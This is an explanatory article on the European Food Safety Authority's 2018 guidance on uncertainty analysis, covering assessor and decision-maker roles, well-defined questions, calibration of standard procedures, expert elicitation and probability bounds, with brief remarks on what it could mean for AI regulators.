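# EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis and what it could offer regulators of AI

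## What EFSA does and why it set rules for uncertainty

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is the European Union agency that gives scientific advice on the safety of food and animal feed. It also covers nutrition, animal health and welfare, plant health and genetically modified organisms. In January 2018 its Scientific Committee, which keeps working methods consistent across the agency, published *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). The guidance requires EFSA's scientists to state, in every assessment, which sources of uncertainty they found and how these together affect the conclusion. A source of uncertainty is a limit in data, methods or knowledge that could change the conclusion, such as an animal study that departs from the standard protocol or a survey with too few food samples.

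### Who advises and who decides

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created EFSA after a series of food crises, when the existing system of scientific advice could no longer keep up with demand. *Transparency in Risk Assessment* (Barlow, Chesson and colleagues, 2009) gives two of the main reasons for founding the agency: to increase consumers' confidence in food-safety assessment and to separate risk assessment clearly from risk management.

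An assessment begins when the European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state puts a question to EFSA, or when EFSA takes one up on its own initiative. If a product needs authorisation before sale, as pesticides and food additives do, the company that wants to sell it supplies a dossier of studies. A working group of experts generally drafts an answer, which is reviewed and adopted by a panel of independent scientists whom EFSA recruits from outside through open applications. The panels act by majority and record minority opinions. Commission staff may attend the meetings, but the 2002 regulation forbids them to seek to influence the discussion. After EFSA issues its opinion, the Commission and the member states decide what to do, and they may weigh technical, social, ethical and economic considerations alongside the science. Article 3 of the regulation defines this second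 activity, risk management, as "the process, distinct from risk assessment, of weighing policy alternatives".

The 2018 guidance calls the two roles assessor and decision-maker. An assessor is anyone who produces a scientific assessment and analyses its uncertainty. A decision-maker is anyone who uses the finished assessment to make a decision, such as the Commission. Assessors have to characterise the uncertainty, and decision-makers have to resolve its impact, which means deciding whether and how to act differently because of it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), the long opinion that accompanies the guidance, explains that the roles are split because judging how well the evidence supports a conclusion takes scientific expertise, while weighing that conclusion against economics, law and society's values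 takes other kinds of expertise.

Suppose, to use numbers from the same opinion, that an assessor estimates people's exposure to a chemical at 10 and the safe dose at 20, in the same units. Both figures are estimates, so the decision-maker has to know whether the uncertainty around them is large enough for the real exposure to exceed the real safe dose. If the assessor writes only that the uncertainty is "low", the decision-maker has to guess, although the assessor, who studied the evidence, is better placed to do so. If the assessor writes a phrase such as "no concern", they have judged both how probable harm is and whether that probability is acceptable, and the second judgement belongs to the decision-maker.

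Decision-makers also have to settle how much certainty is enough, because EU food law often uses the word "ensure" when it deals with protection from harm, and complete certainty is never possible. Ideally they would name the level before the assessment starts. The Committee concedes that they often cannot, because the answer depends on the costs and benefits of the case, and it suggests that assessors could then report their results at several levels of certainty. Assessors and decision-makers therefore need to keep talking, even though their roles are separate. Commission officials whom the Committee met while it prepared the guidance also saw room for improvement in this communication, particularly in how the two sides frame the question and word the conclusion.

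### Uncertainty and variability

The guidance defines uncertainty as "all types of limitations in available knowledge" that affect which answers to a question are possible and how likely each is. Variability, by contrast, means real differences between people, places or times. Everyday speech does not separate the two, and neither do many statistics, because a probability distribution can represent either.

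The chemical behind the exposure figure of 10 might be a contaminant in breakfast cereal. Exposure would differ from person to person because some packets contain more of it than others, some people eat a large bowl every morning while others eat none, and children weigh less than adults. These differences are variability, and research cannot remove them. If laboratories have tested only a dozen packets, there is also uncertainty, because the assessors don't know the average concentration well or how contaminated the worst packets are. More testing would probably reduce that uncertainty, although new research sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had considered and leaves assessors less sure than before.

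The distinction matters because uncertainty and variability have different remedies. A decision-maker can respond to uncertainty by paying for more data, and to variability by trying to change the differences themselves, for instance by taking steps to lower the highest exposures. The two are also connected, because the more the packets differ, the more of them a laboratory must test to estimate the average to a given precision. Which differences matter depends on the question being assessed. For harm from a single heavy dose, assessors need the spread of concentrations from packet to packet, while for harm that builds up over years they generally use the mean.

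"Available", in the definition, means available to the particular assessors at the time of the assessment, within the time and resources they have. Uncertainty in this sense is the assessors' own, and Benford and colleagues say there is no single "true" uncertainty for them to discover. A relevant study that the assessors could not obtain adds to their uncertainty even if other scientists know its results. An urgent assessment is, other things being equal, more uncertain than a slow one. Two competent groups may also report different degrees of uncertainty about the same question, and the Committee regards such a difference as useful information for the decision-maker. Assessors can only analyse the sources of uncertainty they have identified. What EFSA calls overall uncertainty is their uncertainty about the conclusion when they take all these identified sources together, so it leaves out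 any source nobody thought of.

### From encouragement to obligation

The legal background lies mainly in two articles of the 2002 regulation. Article 6 requires risk assessment to be independent, objective and transparent. The Scientific Committee infers from "transparent" that assessors must be open about scientific uncertainty and its effect on their conclusions. Article 7 contains the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take provisional measures while they wait for better information when an assessment has identified possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time, which depends in part on the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty. A decision-maker could hardly apply Article 7 well without learning from the assessors what remains uncertain and what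 might resolve it. Neither article mentions probability or prescribes any method of uncertainty analysis, and EFSA slowly developed its own approach to both.

The first step was an opinion that the Scientific Committee adopted in December 2006 and published in January 2007. It dealt only with dietary exposure, meaning how much of a substance people take in with their food. The Committee proposed three tiers of analysis. Assessors would first describe the uncertainties in words, using a table to organize them. If that was not enough, they would calculate with fixed values, and after that with probabilities. The Committee "strongly encouraged" the panels to evaluate uncertainty systematically but did not require it.

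In 2009 the Committee extended the principle from exposure to all of EFSA's scientific outputs. Barlow and colleagues wanted each output to describe the types of uncertainty that the assessors encountered, their relative importance and their influence on the result. They also adopted a sentence from the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards sponsored by two United Nations bodies, under which assessors should quantify uncertainty "to the extent that is scientifically achievable". A panel reluctant to use numbers could read that phrase as permission to avoid them, and the Committee later felt the need to explain it. By 2018 the Committee took it to mean that assessors should include as many of the identified sources of uncertainty as possible in a quantitative judgement, using simple methods where these are enough, and leave out only the sources they cannot quantify.

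Work on general guidance began after July 2012, when a newly constituted Scientific Committee made uncertainty one of its priorities. The formal mandate followed in 2013 and covered every step of risk assessment, from identifying a hazard to characterising the risk. The Committee then widened the task to all types of scientific assessment, because some EFSA units assess benefits or efficacy instead of risks. Its working group surveyed the panels on the uncertainties they encountered and how they handled them, and studied what other bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had done.

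In June 2015 EFSA released a 219-page draft for public consultation. Under this draft, uncertainty analysis would become "unconditional" for panels and staff once a trial was complete. EFSA thought it premature to prescribe specific methods, because it had not yet tried most of them in enough assessments to know how useful they were. For the trial, it used a revised draft of 274 pages, dated March 2016, which every panel and unit applied to at least one assessment over a year. At a workshop afterwards, EFSA agreed to divide the text in two. On 24 January 2018 it published a concise guidance for daily use and a much longer supporting opinion, which contains the reasoning and the details of the methods.

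During the trial the Committee also heard the suggestion that some types of assessment might not need an uncertainty analysis. It looked at the examples and rejected the idea. Part of its answer was practical. For instance, the methods can be scaled down to fit an urgent deadline. The Committee also argued that whoever puts a question to EFSA does not know the answer, or is not sure of it. If the amount of uncertainty made no difference to what they did next, they could guess and save the expense of an assessment. Asking therefore implies that uncertainty matters to their decision, so the reply has to include some information about it.

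This argument seems right, and it applies to a literature review as much as to a pesticide, but it does not establish that the information must be expressed as a number. The Committee relies on separate reasons for that, chiefly that different readers understand the same words differently and that many decisions depend on comparing quantities, as in the case of the 10 and the 20.

### What is obligatory, and for whom

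In the final text, as in the draft, the application of the guidance is "unconditional for EFSA", but the unconditional requirements are narrower than that may suggest. Assessors must identify the sources of uncertainty and characterise their overall impact on the conclusion. They must report both clearly and unambiguously, in a form that suits the decision-makers and any legislation that applies. The law on some products calls for a plain positive or negative answer. Assessors may give one if they and the decision-makers share an understanding of how probable a conclusion must be to count as certain enough, and if the analysis behind it is recorded somewhere. These requirements also apply to urgent work. They are lightest for routine assessments that follow an agreed procedure with a built-in allowance for the usual uncertainties. In those assessments, assessors need only check for unusual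 uncertainties and, if they find none, report that.

EFSA requires its panels to address uncertainty but does not strictly require them to use probability. Benford and colleagues recommend that assessors quantify the combined impact of as many of the identified uncertainties as possible, using probability. The wording differs in the supporting opinion, where the same recommendation appears with "should" and, in one passage, as a "requirement". The sensible reading is that this is a strong recommendation with an exception. Assessors who cannot include a source of uncertainty in a probability, even roughly, must describe it in words and make clear that their conclusion depends on an assumption about it.

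Assessors may choose their method, as long as the result meets the unconditional requirements. They may make one collective judgement about everything at once, build a computer simulation with a probability distribution for each input, or do something in between. A single prescribed method would hardly have suited an agency that deals with plant pests, microbes and chemicals, sometimes within days and sometimes over years. The Committee encourages each panel to choose the options relevant to its field and write them into its procedures. EFSA announced in *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’* that general scientific areas would start in autumn 2018 and regulated products, such as pesticides and food additives, would follow later.

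According to EFSA's web page *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, the guidance binds the experts on EFSA's panels and their working groups, EFSA's scientific staff, and organisations that carry out scientific work on EFSA's behalf. The list does not include companies that submit dossiers, so a manufacturer that seeks approval for a pesticide has no duty under the guidance to analyse the uncertainty of its own studies. The panel, however, has to look for weaknesses in those studies, such as poor reporting or departures from test guidelines. The guidance also does not bind the Commission or the member states, whose handling of uncertainty in their own decisions lies outside EFSA's remit.

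AI regulators now receive risk assessments that developers write about their own models. In the European Union, these go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. EFSA's rules are relevant to regulators as a detailed and tested account of what an assessor should disclose about uncertainty. But EFSA wrote them for independent scientists, while a developer has an interest in what its assessment concludes.

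## Defining the question and listing the sources of uncertainty

Assessors begin an uncertainty analysis by settling the wording of the question, because they cannot say how sure they are of an answer while they disagree about what the question means. An assessment, or part of one, sets out to answer a yes/no question, called the question of interest, or to determine a number, called the quantity of interest. Benford and colleagues call either one well-defined if assessors would be sure to agree on the answer after a specified study.

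A question can be well-defined even if the study that would answer it could never be carried out. Nobody could weigh everyone in the EU at the same moment, but the population's mean body weight on a given date is well-defined because it is clear what measurement would settle it. Benford and colleagues also suggest asking whether one could bet on the answer. People can bet on the final score of a match, but not on whether it will be a "good game", because they would disagree about who had won.

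Some properties, such as genotoxicity (the ability to damage genetic material), are hard to define even through an imaginary study. In such cases assessors can define the question by the official procedure for answering it, including the data it requires and the criteria for interpreting them.

### Rewriting a vague question

Assessors should check a draft question word by word. They need to remove "high" because it is ambiguous, and "negligible", "safe" and "no concern" because they imply that the risk is acceptable. Where possible, they should replace such words with numbers.

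In 2008 EFSA assessed the risk from Chinese milk powder contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical that can cause stones to form in the body. A parent or minister might have asked, "Are biscuits and chocolate made with this milk powder safe for children in Europe?" This leaves unclear which children, how much they eat, over what period, and what would count as unsafe. A well-defined version could be "Did more than 5% of children aged 3 to 10 living in the EU in October 2008 take in, on average over that month, more than 0.5 milligrams of melamine per kilogram of body weight per day from biscuits, milk toffee and chocolate?"

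The figure of 0.5 milligrams was EFSA's tolerable daily intake at the time, the amount that people could consume every day of their lives without appreciable risk. The age range, the month and the 5% are illustrative. An imaginary study that recorded and analysed everything these children ate would answer the rewritten question. Because the answer is yes or no, assessors can state their uncertainty about it as a probability. They can do the same for a conclusion reached by reading and argument alone, as long as they word it precisely enough to be true or false.

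Decision-makers have to agree to the wording of the main question, since the 5% and the age range determine who is protected. Assessors can agree among themselves on the wording of subsidiary questions, such as the mean concentration of melamine in the milk powder. The rewritten question is precise, but it leaves out toddlers and all other foods made with milk powder, so assessors could answer it correctly and still miss the children at greatest risk. Benford and colleagues still insist on precision, because they doubt that science can assess a question at all if assessors cannot define it well.

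### Searching every input and every method

Assessors next look for sources of uncertainty, preferably from the planning stage onwards. They list the main parts of the assessment, such as hazard and exposure, and then all the data, estimates, default values and expert judgements used in each part. They examine these inputs one at a time, then the methods used to draw a conclusion from them. Benford and colleagues supply a checklist of common types of uncertainty in inputs and methods. Entries in the same row of the table below are unrelated.

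| Uncertainty about inputs | Uncertainty about methods |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Ambiguity |
| Accuracy and precision of measurements | Excluded factors |
| Sampling | Assumptions about distributions |
| Missing data within studies | Use of fixed values |
| Missing studies | Relationship between the parts of the assessment |
| Assumptions about inputs | Evidence for the structure of the assessment |
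| Statistical estimates | Handling of evidence from the literature |
| Extrapolation | Expert judgement |
| Other | Calibration or validation with independent data |
| | Dependency between sources of uncertainty |
| | Other |

The supporting opinion attaches questions to each entry, which help clarify the less obvious entries. An input is ambiguous if, for instance, a diet survey reports how many "biscuits" people ate without saying whether these had a milk filling. "Statistical estimates" is on the list because a confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, mainly the part that comes from measuring a sample, so assessors have to ask what else could be wrong. "Extrapolation" applies when the evidence comes from different people, places or times than those in the question.

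Among the uncertainties in an assessment's methods, an excluded factor might be another food that contains the same contaminant. Assumptions about distributions concern the shape of the curve that represents differences between people, such as whether it has a long tail of very heavy eaters. A fixed value is a single number used for something variable or uncertain, such as the 20 kilograms used for a child's weight in EFSA's melamine calculations. Two sources of uncertainty are dependent if learning more about one would change the assessors' view of the other. For instance, if two untested chemicals have similar structures, evidence that one is toxic makes it more likely that the other is too.

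Scientists already have checklists for appraising particular types of published study, with questions such as whether a trial assigned its participants at random. Benford and colleagues recommend using these where they fit. But the checklists mainly cover flaws within a study and hardly address how assessors use its results, so every panel needs the right-hand column.

Assessors should list every source of uncertainty that might affect the conclusion, including those whose relevance they doubt, and should not spend long deciding the type of each source. If the list is too long for the main report, the less important entries can go in an annex.

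### Ranking the sources

Assessors rank the sources by how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the final conclusion, so they do not have to study every source on a long list closely. A source's contribution depends on the size of its uncertainty and on its influence, meaning how strongly the result responds to that uncertainty.

*Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions* (Pedersen, 2017) tested the draft guidance on an invented pesticide, and its results show that a small uncertainty can deserve more attention than a large one. In the most exposed group, Dutch children, the estimated long-term intake was 92.2% of the acceptable daily intake, the pesticide equivalent of the tolerable daily intake. Potatoes accounted for 83.6 percentage points of this and cauliflower for 1.2. If cauliflower contained twice as much of the pesticide as estimated, the total would rise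 only to 93.4%, but if potatoes contained 10% more than estimated, it would pass 100%.

Assessors can rank sources of uncertainty roughly by expert judgement, for instance using plus and minus signs to show the direction and size of each effect. If the assessment includes a calculation, they can do a simple sensitivity analysis by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. To test a choice about a model's structure, they may have to repeat the assessment with a different structure.

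Assessors use the early ranking to decide which sources to analyse separately and which to leave for a collective judgement at the end. Low-ranked sources stay on the list. A further ranking at the end helps decision-makers see which research would reduce the uncertainty most.

### Four types of assessment

How much of this work assessors have to do depends on the type of assessment. Benford and colleagues distinguish four.

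A standardised assessment follows a procedure that sets out every step in advance and that assessors and decision-makers have accepted as an adequate basis for decisions. These procedures are common for products that need authorisation, such as pesticides. The procedure should already define the question and specify the studies and calculations. Assessors look only for sources of uncertainty that the procedure does not cover, and if they find none, they record that they checked.

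Case-specific assessments have no ready-made procedure, so assessors plan each one and follow all the steps above. They can still use standard elements, such as a default body weight. The supporting opinion advises them to start simply in most cases and refine the analysis only as far as the decision requires.

In an urgent assessment, assessors reserve some time to go through the main parts and note any sources of uncertainty they can think of. They then judge the combined effect of all these in a single step. Their conclusion has to reflect the extra uncertainty from working fast, and a fuller assessment may follow.

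The remaining type is the development or revision of a procedure. The assessors examine how well the procedure would perform across all the products regulators intend to use it for.

### The factor of 100

Standardised assessments save work because they separate standard from non-standard uncertainty. A standard uncertainty is one that the agreed procedure already allows for. The best-known such allowance is the default factor of 100 in toxicology.

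Toxicologists often have to infer a tolerable dose for people from animal experiments. They take a dose that did no observable harm to the animals and divide it by 100. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration did this for melamine. In a 13-week study, rats given 63 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day did not develop stones, so the agency set the tolerable daily intake for people at 0.63 milligrams per kilogram. (EFSA's figure of 0.5 came from an older European assessment.) The factor of 100 dates from the 1950s, and toxicologists later interpreted it as 10 times 10, with one 10 for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the test animals and the other for differences in sensitivity between people.

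The ratio between the harmless dose in animals and the harmless dose in a sensitive person varies from chemical to chemical. The default factor of 100 should be large enough that only a small share of chemicals have a higher ratio. Assessors who have no data on a new chemical do not know where its ratio falls in the range, so the variability between chemicals becomes their uncertainty about this one. They have the same reason to use 100 for every other chemical without data.

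Non-standard uncertainty is any uncertainty the procedure does not cover, such as flaws in a company's studies or doubts about whether a default value suits the case. A missing study is a standard uncertainty if the procedure prescribes an extra factor for it. If assessors have to choose the factor themselves, the uncertainty is non-standard and they must evaluate it.

### Calibrating a procedure once

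Assessors need not analyse standard uncertainties each time if someone has analysed them once for the whole class of products. Benford and colleagues call this calibration. Assessors first specify exactly what the assessment procedure involves and which products it is for. They then agree with the decision-makers on the management objective, which states what the procedure should protect, against how large an effect, and over what area and period. Next they carry out a full uncertainty analysis of how well the procedure would achieve this objective. They might estimate what share of harmful products it would let through and what share of harmless ones it would stop.

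Decision-makers judge whether the result is good enough. If it is not, the assessors change something, such as the size of a safety factor or the data applicants must supply, and repeat the analysis. A calibrated procedure will still sometimes underestimate a risk, but rarely enough that decision-makers accept it. Any fixed set of tests for AI models would need similar evidence before a regulator could rely on it this way.

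Real outcomes can help with calibration. Benford and colleagues report that EFSA checked its procedure for assessing the acute risk of pesticides to birds against bird deaths in field experiments and the pesticides' history of use. For the standard equations that estimate people's short-term intake of pesticides from food, EFSA instead used probabilistic models to see what proportion of the population the equations protected.

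Calibration also determines how much non-standard uncertainty a procedure can absorb. Suppose a safety factor of 80 would give exactly the protection decision-makers want. If the procedure used 80, any appreciable non-standard uncertainty could reduce protection below that level. Rounding the factor up to 100 would leave some margin.

If a deviation is minor, assessors may only need to estimate how far it could change the result. If it is substantial, the procedure may no longer apply, and they have to do a case-specific assessment. The same can happen when they refine an assessment by replacing a cautious default with a more realistic value, because this removes some of the caution the procedure relied on.

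### The pilot on pesticide residues

Pedersen's pilot, part of the trial year before EFSA adopted the guidance, tested this approach on a routine task. Companies apply to change maximum residue levels, the legal limits on pesticide residues in food, and EFSA has three months to give an opinion on each application. For the pilot, EFSA paid the Dutch pesticide authority to invent data for a fungicide on potatoes, tomatoes and cauliflower, and to evaluate the data as a national authority would.

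The potatoes narrowly passed the standard test. Consumers' estimated short-term exposure was 98.4% of the acute reference dose, the limit for short-term intake. But the residue trials had measured only the fungicide, not a similarly toxic breakdown product that forms in stored potatoes. To allow for this product, the assessors had multiplied the residues by 1.2, a factor they took from a study of how potatoes break down the fungicide. Such studies serve mainly to identify breakdown products rather than measure their amounts, so the factor was a non-standard uncertainty. A factor of about 1.22 would have pushed the estimate over the limit, and at one point in the study the measured factor was 1.21. Pedersen put the probability that exposure would exceed the limit at 33–66%.

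This result is striking for a crop that had passed, but it concerns the exposure that the standard calculation would give if the assessors knew the right factor. The pilot did not examine the caution built into the rest of the procedure, so the result is not the probability that consumers would be harmed. The judgement also rested on invented data and was not formally elicited from experts.

Cauliflower failed the standard test because estimated exposure was 104.3% of the limit. The procedure assumes that people eat it raw, but boiling roughly halves the residue. Exposure would stay within the limit if people boiled at least 8% of the cauliflower in the large portion used for the calculation, which Pedersen judged 90–99% probable. This may not be enough to let the cauliflower pass. Pedersen pointed out that the cautious assumption about raw cauliflower might be compensating for too little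 caution elsewhere in the procedure. Assessors who dropped that assumption would also have to analyse the standard uncertainties, and no guidance explained how to do that for pesticides.

Sorting the sources into standard and non-standard was also difficult. In one cauliflower trial the residue was 0.71 milligrams per kilogram, while no other trial gave more than 0.26, and nobody could explain the difference. The Dutch authority regarded the uncertainty about this value as non-standard, but EFSA regarded it as standard because the normal procedure is to keep an unexplained high value in the calculation. Pedersen concluded that it "was not always evident" whether the procedure adequately covered a source.

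The pilot took extra time, partly because the assessors had to develop a strategy and design tables for the analysis. This would be less of a burden once the work became routine. They found it easy to calculate how far an input would have to change before exposure passed the limit. Pedersen expected probability judgements to be among the harder parts to introduce. EFSA's pesticides panel supported the approach but recommended a reference document that would identify and assess the uncertainties inherent in the standard procedures. Without one, assessors have to decide what a procedure covers while they are using it.

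### Sources nobody looks for and procedures nobody has calibrated

The pilot provides little evidence about whether assessors would find sources of uncertainty that nobody had pointed out to them. Its designers deliberately put several sources into the invented data, so it mainly tested what assessors do with a source once they know about it.

Any checklist is of limited help in finding sources of uncertainty. The entry "excluded factors" reminds assessors to ask what they have left out, but they can name only the factors they know about. Benford and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and want experts from all the relevant disciplines to help find sources. They also encourage panels to keep lists of the non-standard uncertainties they meet often. These measures work best for familiar problems, because the lists come from experience. With a new technology or an unfamiliar hazard,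 a short list of sources may just mean that little is known. The supporting opinion suggests that decision-makers might treat novel issues differently from those with a long history of research, because no analysis covers such gaps.

The other weakness is that a procedure may never have been calibrated. Many of EFSA's procedures developed over time and are accepted by convention. For the acute risk that pesticides pose to mammals, EFSA had no field data and relied on expert judgement alone. The factor of 100 has better support, because researchers have since compared it with data on how much chemicals differ. Benford and colleagues say that for many other factors it is hard to establish why a particular value was chosen or which sources of uncertainty it covers. Assessors then have no firm basis for calling a source standard or non-standard, which may explain some of the difficulty in the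 pilot.

The Scientific Committee proposed that panels calibrate each uncalibrated procedure when its guidance document next came up for revision, rather than suspend them all, which would hardly have been practical. Until then, panels could either analyse non-standard uncertainties on the assumption that the procedure itself was adequate, or go on using the procedure unchanged.

Either choice leaves a period in which finding no non-standard uncertainties can give too much reassurance. When assessors find none, EFSA advises its communicators to state that the assessment followed a standardised procedure that "takes account of standard uncertainties". That statement rests on analysis if the procedure has been calibrated, and is otherwise an assumption. Decision-makers cannot tell which unless the assessors also say whether and when anyone calibrated the procedure.

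## Expressing and combining uncertainty as probability

Once assessors have defined the question and listed the sources of uncertainty, they have to state how sure they are of the answer. EFSA recommends that they express this as a probability, even if they reached the answer by reading studies and weighing arguments rather than by calculation. Many people objected to this recommendation during the public consultation and the trial year, and Benford and colleagues list 26 concerns and reply to each.

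### What the probability means

Statisticians disagree about what a probability can describe. Frequentists apply it only to things that vary, such as the roll of a die or the amount of a contaminant in different packets of cereal. They do not use it for doubts about whether a study was well conducted, or whether a result in rats holds for people. Such doubts are often important in food safety, so EFSA takes the subjectivist, or Bayesian, view that a probability expresses how sure a particular person is, given what they know.

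In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave this idea a practical meaning. If a contract pays one euro when a statement is true and nothing when it is false, a person's probability for the statement is the value in euros they place on the contract. Someone who values it at 75 cents has a probability of 75%, which means they think the statement is three times as likely to be true as false.

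The contract makes sense for any statement, as long as everyone would agree on whether it has to pay. This is why EFSA wants questions to be well-defined, and why even a conclusion without numbers can have a probability. For example, if assessors have specified what study would settle whether a certain additive causes liver tumours in rats, the conclusion that it does is either true or false, and they can be 60% or 95% sure of it.

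Expressing certainty as a probability has two advantages over using words. People can compare their uncertainty with something familiar, such as the toss of a coin, which makes different experts' judgements comparable. If everyone in a working group calls a conclusion "likely", some may have 60% in mind and others 95%, and they may never find out. De Finetti's definition also implies that the ordinary mathematics of probability applies to personal judgements, so assessors can combine their views on hazard and exposure to calculate what they imply about risk.

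EFSA prefers data to unaided judgement where suitable data exist, but assessors may have to reinterpret the statistics. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Strictly, this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in one particular interval. Benford and colleagues consider it reasonable to read it that way if the assessors have no other important information about the value, consider nothing in the interval impossible, and have no particular doubts about the study. Otherwise, assessors can widen the interval or lower the probability.

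The probability describes the assessors' uncertainty, not the variability between people. The melamine question was whether more than 5% of children exceeded a certain intake. An assessor who answers "yes, with 80% probability" is 80% sure that more than 5% of children exceeded it, and does not mean that 80% of children did.

### The scale

Experts seldom have an exact figure in mind, so they may give an approximate probability, which is a range such as "less than 5%". Benford and colleagues take this to mean that the experts would arrive at a figure within the range if they took the time to be precise. If the assessment concerns a quantity, experts can give a probability bound, which is an exact or approximate probability that the quantity lies in a stated range or exceeds a stated value. For example, they might give a probability of less than 10% that people's mean exposure exceeds 10 milligrams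 per kilogram of body weight per day.

Experts who find it easier to choose from a list can use EFSA's standard scale.

| Approximate probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 99–100% | Almost certain |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |

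Experts can also answer "more likely than not", which means above 50%. They may combine neighbouring bands, choose a range of their own or give an exact figure. Those who feel very unsure can start with all nine bands and rule out any they do not find credible. If they cannot rule out any, their probability is 0–100%, and they should report the answer as "inconclusive" or "unknown".

EFSA adapted the scale from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes everything that is "very likely". EFSA's bands don't overlap, because its experts were sometimes sure that a probability was above 66% but below 90%. EFSA also replaced "virtually certain" with "almost certain", because its Scientific Committee thought the IPCC's term too strong for 99%.

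Experts should choose a band by its numbers, not its name. When assessors use one of the terms in a report, they should print the percentages beside it. Benford and colleagues cite research in which this made readers interpret the terms more consistently. They also cite research suggesting that the bands should be fitted to what people already understand by each word. The Committee decided against this because experts find it easier to judge whether a probability is above or below simple thresholds such as 50% or 66%.

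### Obtaining probabilities from experts

Psychologists have found several biases in how people judge probabilities. People tend to stay close to the first number they think of (anchoring) and to overestimate the probability of events when they can easily recall examples. In a group, a few members may dominate the discussion, and groups that reach a consensus are often overconfident. Expert knowledge elicitation is a structured, documented way of obtaining probability judgements, designed to counter these biases.

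The simplest procedure is for a working group to agree on a probability at an ordinary meeting. The chair can ask for a range before a best estimate and encourage other views. The group still has to define the question, involve people with the right expertise, review the evidence and record the reasons for its judgement. Benford and colleagues recommend that all assessors have basic training in probability judgements. They also want the record to include the experts' names, reasoning and judgements, but not who said what.

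A semi-formal elicitation adds a neutral facilitator who gives no judgements on the question. The experts receive the evidence in advance and make their own judgements before the group makes one. Benford and colleagues illustrate this with an invented working group estimating the highest share of milk powder in saleable milk chocolate, an input to the melamine calculation. Each member gives a lower and an upper limit, a median that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and two quartiles that split the ranges below and above the median into equally likely parts. After discussion, the group agrees on limits of 20% and 30%, a median of 27.5%, and quartiles of 27% and 28%. A computer then fits a curve to these figures, giving a 90% probability that the true value lies between 26.3% and 28.8%.

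In a formal elicitation, the working group states the problem, a steering group words the question and selects the experts and the method, and an elicitation group then trains and questions the experts. The experts can come from outside EFSA and need not be scientists. For the chocolate question, they might be product developers at large manufacturers.

EFSA's 2014 guidance on formal elicitation describes three methods of merging experts' answers. In the Sheffield method, the experts first make individual judgements, then discuss them and agree on a single distribution. In the Delphi method, a moderator collects the experts' answers and reasons, sends them round and invites revisions, without the experts meeting. The method named after the statistician Roger Cooke averages the answers, weighting each expert's by how well that expert does on test questions.

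The supporting opinion includes an invented Delphi exercise with three chocolate experts. They give their upper and lower limits first, so that they don't anchor on a best guess. One expert starts with a median of 25%, based on her own company's products. After reading the other answers, she accepts that higher shares are possible and raises her median to 28%. Another expert keeps a much wider range than the other two, and the final distribution gives all three equal weight. EFSA does not want experts to compromise just to agree, because any remaining disagreement is part of the uncertainty.

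Cooke's method is the only one of the three that tests experts against known answers. The other two make the process more orderly but do not show whether experts who say "90%" are right nine times out of ten. The 2014 guidance deals mainly with numerical inputs to models. It has no protocol for the probability of a yes/no conclusion or for approximate probabilities, although the scale prompts experts to give both. Benford and colleagues recommended that EFSA fill this gap.

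### One judgement or several

The quickest way to combine sources of uncertainty is to review them all together and state one probability for the conclusion, as assessors do in urgent assessments. However, people are often poor at combining probabilities in their heads. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 90% probable, the conclusion is only 59% probable.

Benford and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors quantify the largest sources of uncertainty separately and combine them by calculation. They also advise against combining verbal ratings by a fixed rule, such as a matrix in which "medium" and "high" always make "high", unless the assessors can justify that particular rule.

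### Logic models

When a conclusion follows from the answers to several yes/no questions, assessors can set out the reasoning as a logic model. In an AND model, the conclusion is "yes" only if every answer is "yes". In an OR model, one "yes" is enough. Assessors can also link AND and OR models.

Suppose a plant pest will establish itself in the EU if it arrives on imported plants or in wood packaging, and if the climate suits it. Assessors might give a 20% probability that it arrives on plants, 10% that it arrives in packaging and 50% that the climate suits it. If the three are independent, the probability that the pest arrives by neither route is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the probability that it arrives by at least one is 28%. Multiplying this by 50% gives a 14% probability that the pest will establish itself.

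The same calculation works with ranges. If a pest is "unlikely" (10–33%) to arrive and "likely" (66–90%) to survive if it does, the probability of both is about 7–30%. This range covers parts of two bands, which nobody could have worked out from the words alone.

Multiplying probabilities like this is only correct if the sources of uncertainty are independent. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that an exporter's laboratory test can detect a new contaminant, and 95% sure that the importer's test can. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability that neither test works is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But if both laboratories use the same technique, one test failing would suggest that the other fails too. The probability that neither works could then be as high as 5%, or 20 times greater.

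Benford and colleagues consider the effect of dependence very difficult to judge without calculation. Assessors can estimate the dependence from data or by specialised elicitation, for which they will need expert help, or they can choose a method that works whatever the dependence.

### Probability bounds analysis

Probability bounds analysis is such a method. It takes a probability bound for each input to a calculation and produces one for the result. Benford and colleagues give an example in which assessors multiply the concentration of a substance in food by the amount of food a person eats, to find the person's intake. The assessors judge that:

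- the probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg is less than 10%
- the probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg/day is less than 5%.

It follows that the probability that intake exceeds 2 mg/day is less than 15%.

To prove this, let A stand for a concentration above 10 mg/kg and B for consumption above 0.2 kg/day. If neither A nor B is true, intake cannot exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg/day. An intake above 2 mg/day therefore requires at least one of them to be true, so:

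P(intake > 2) ≤ P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) < 10% + 5% = 15%

Subtracting P(A and B) avoids double-counting cases in which both A and B are true. This term cannot be negative, so leaving it out cannot make the result too low. The proof assumes nothing else about the term, so the 15% limit holds whatever the dependence between concentration and consumption.

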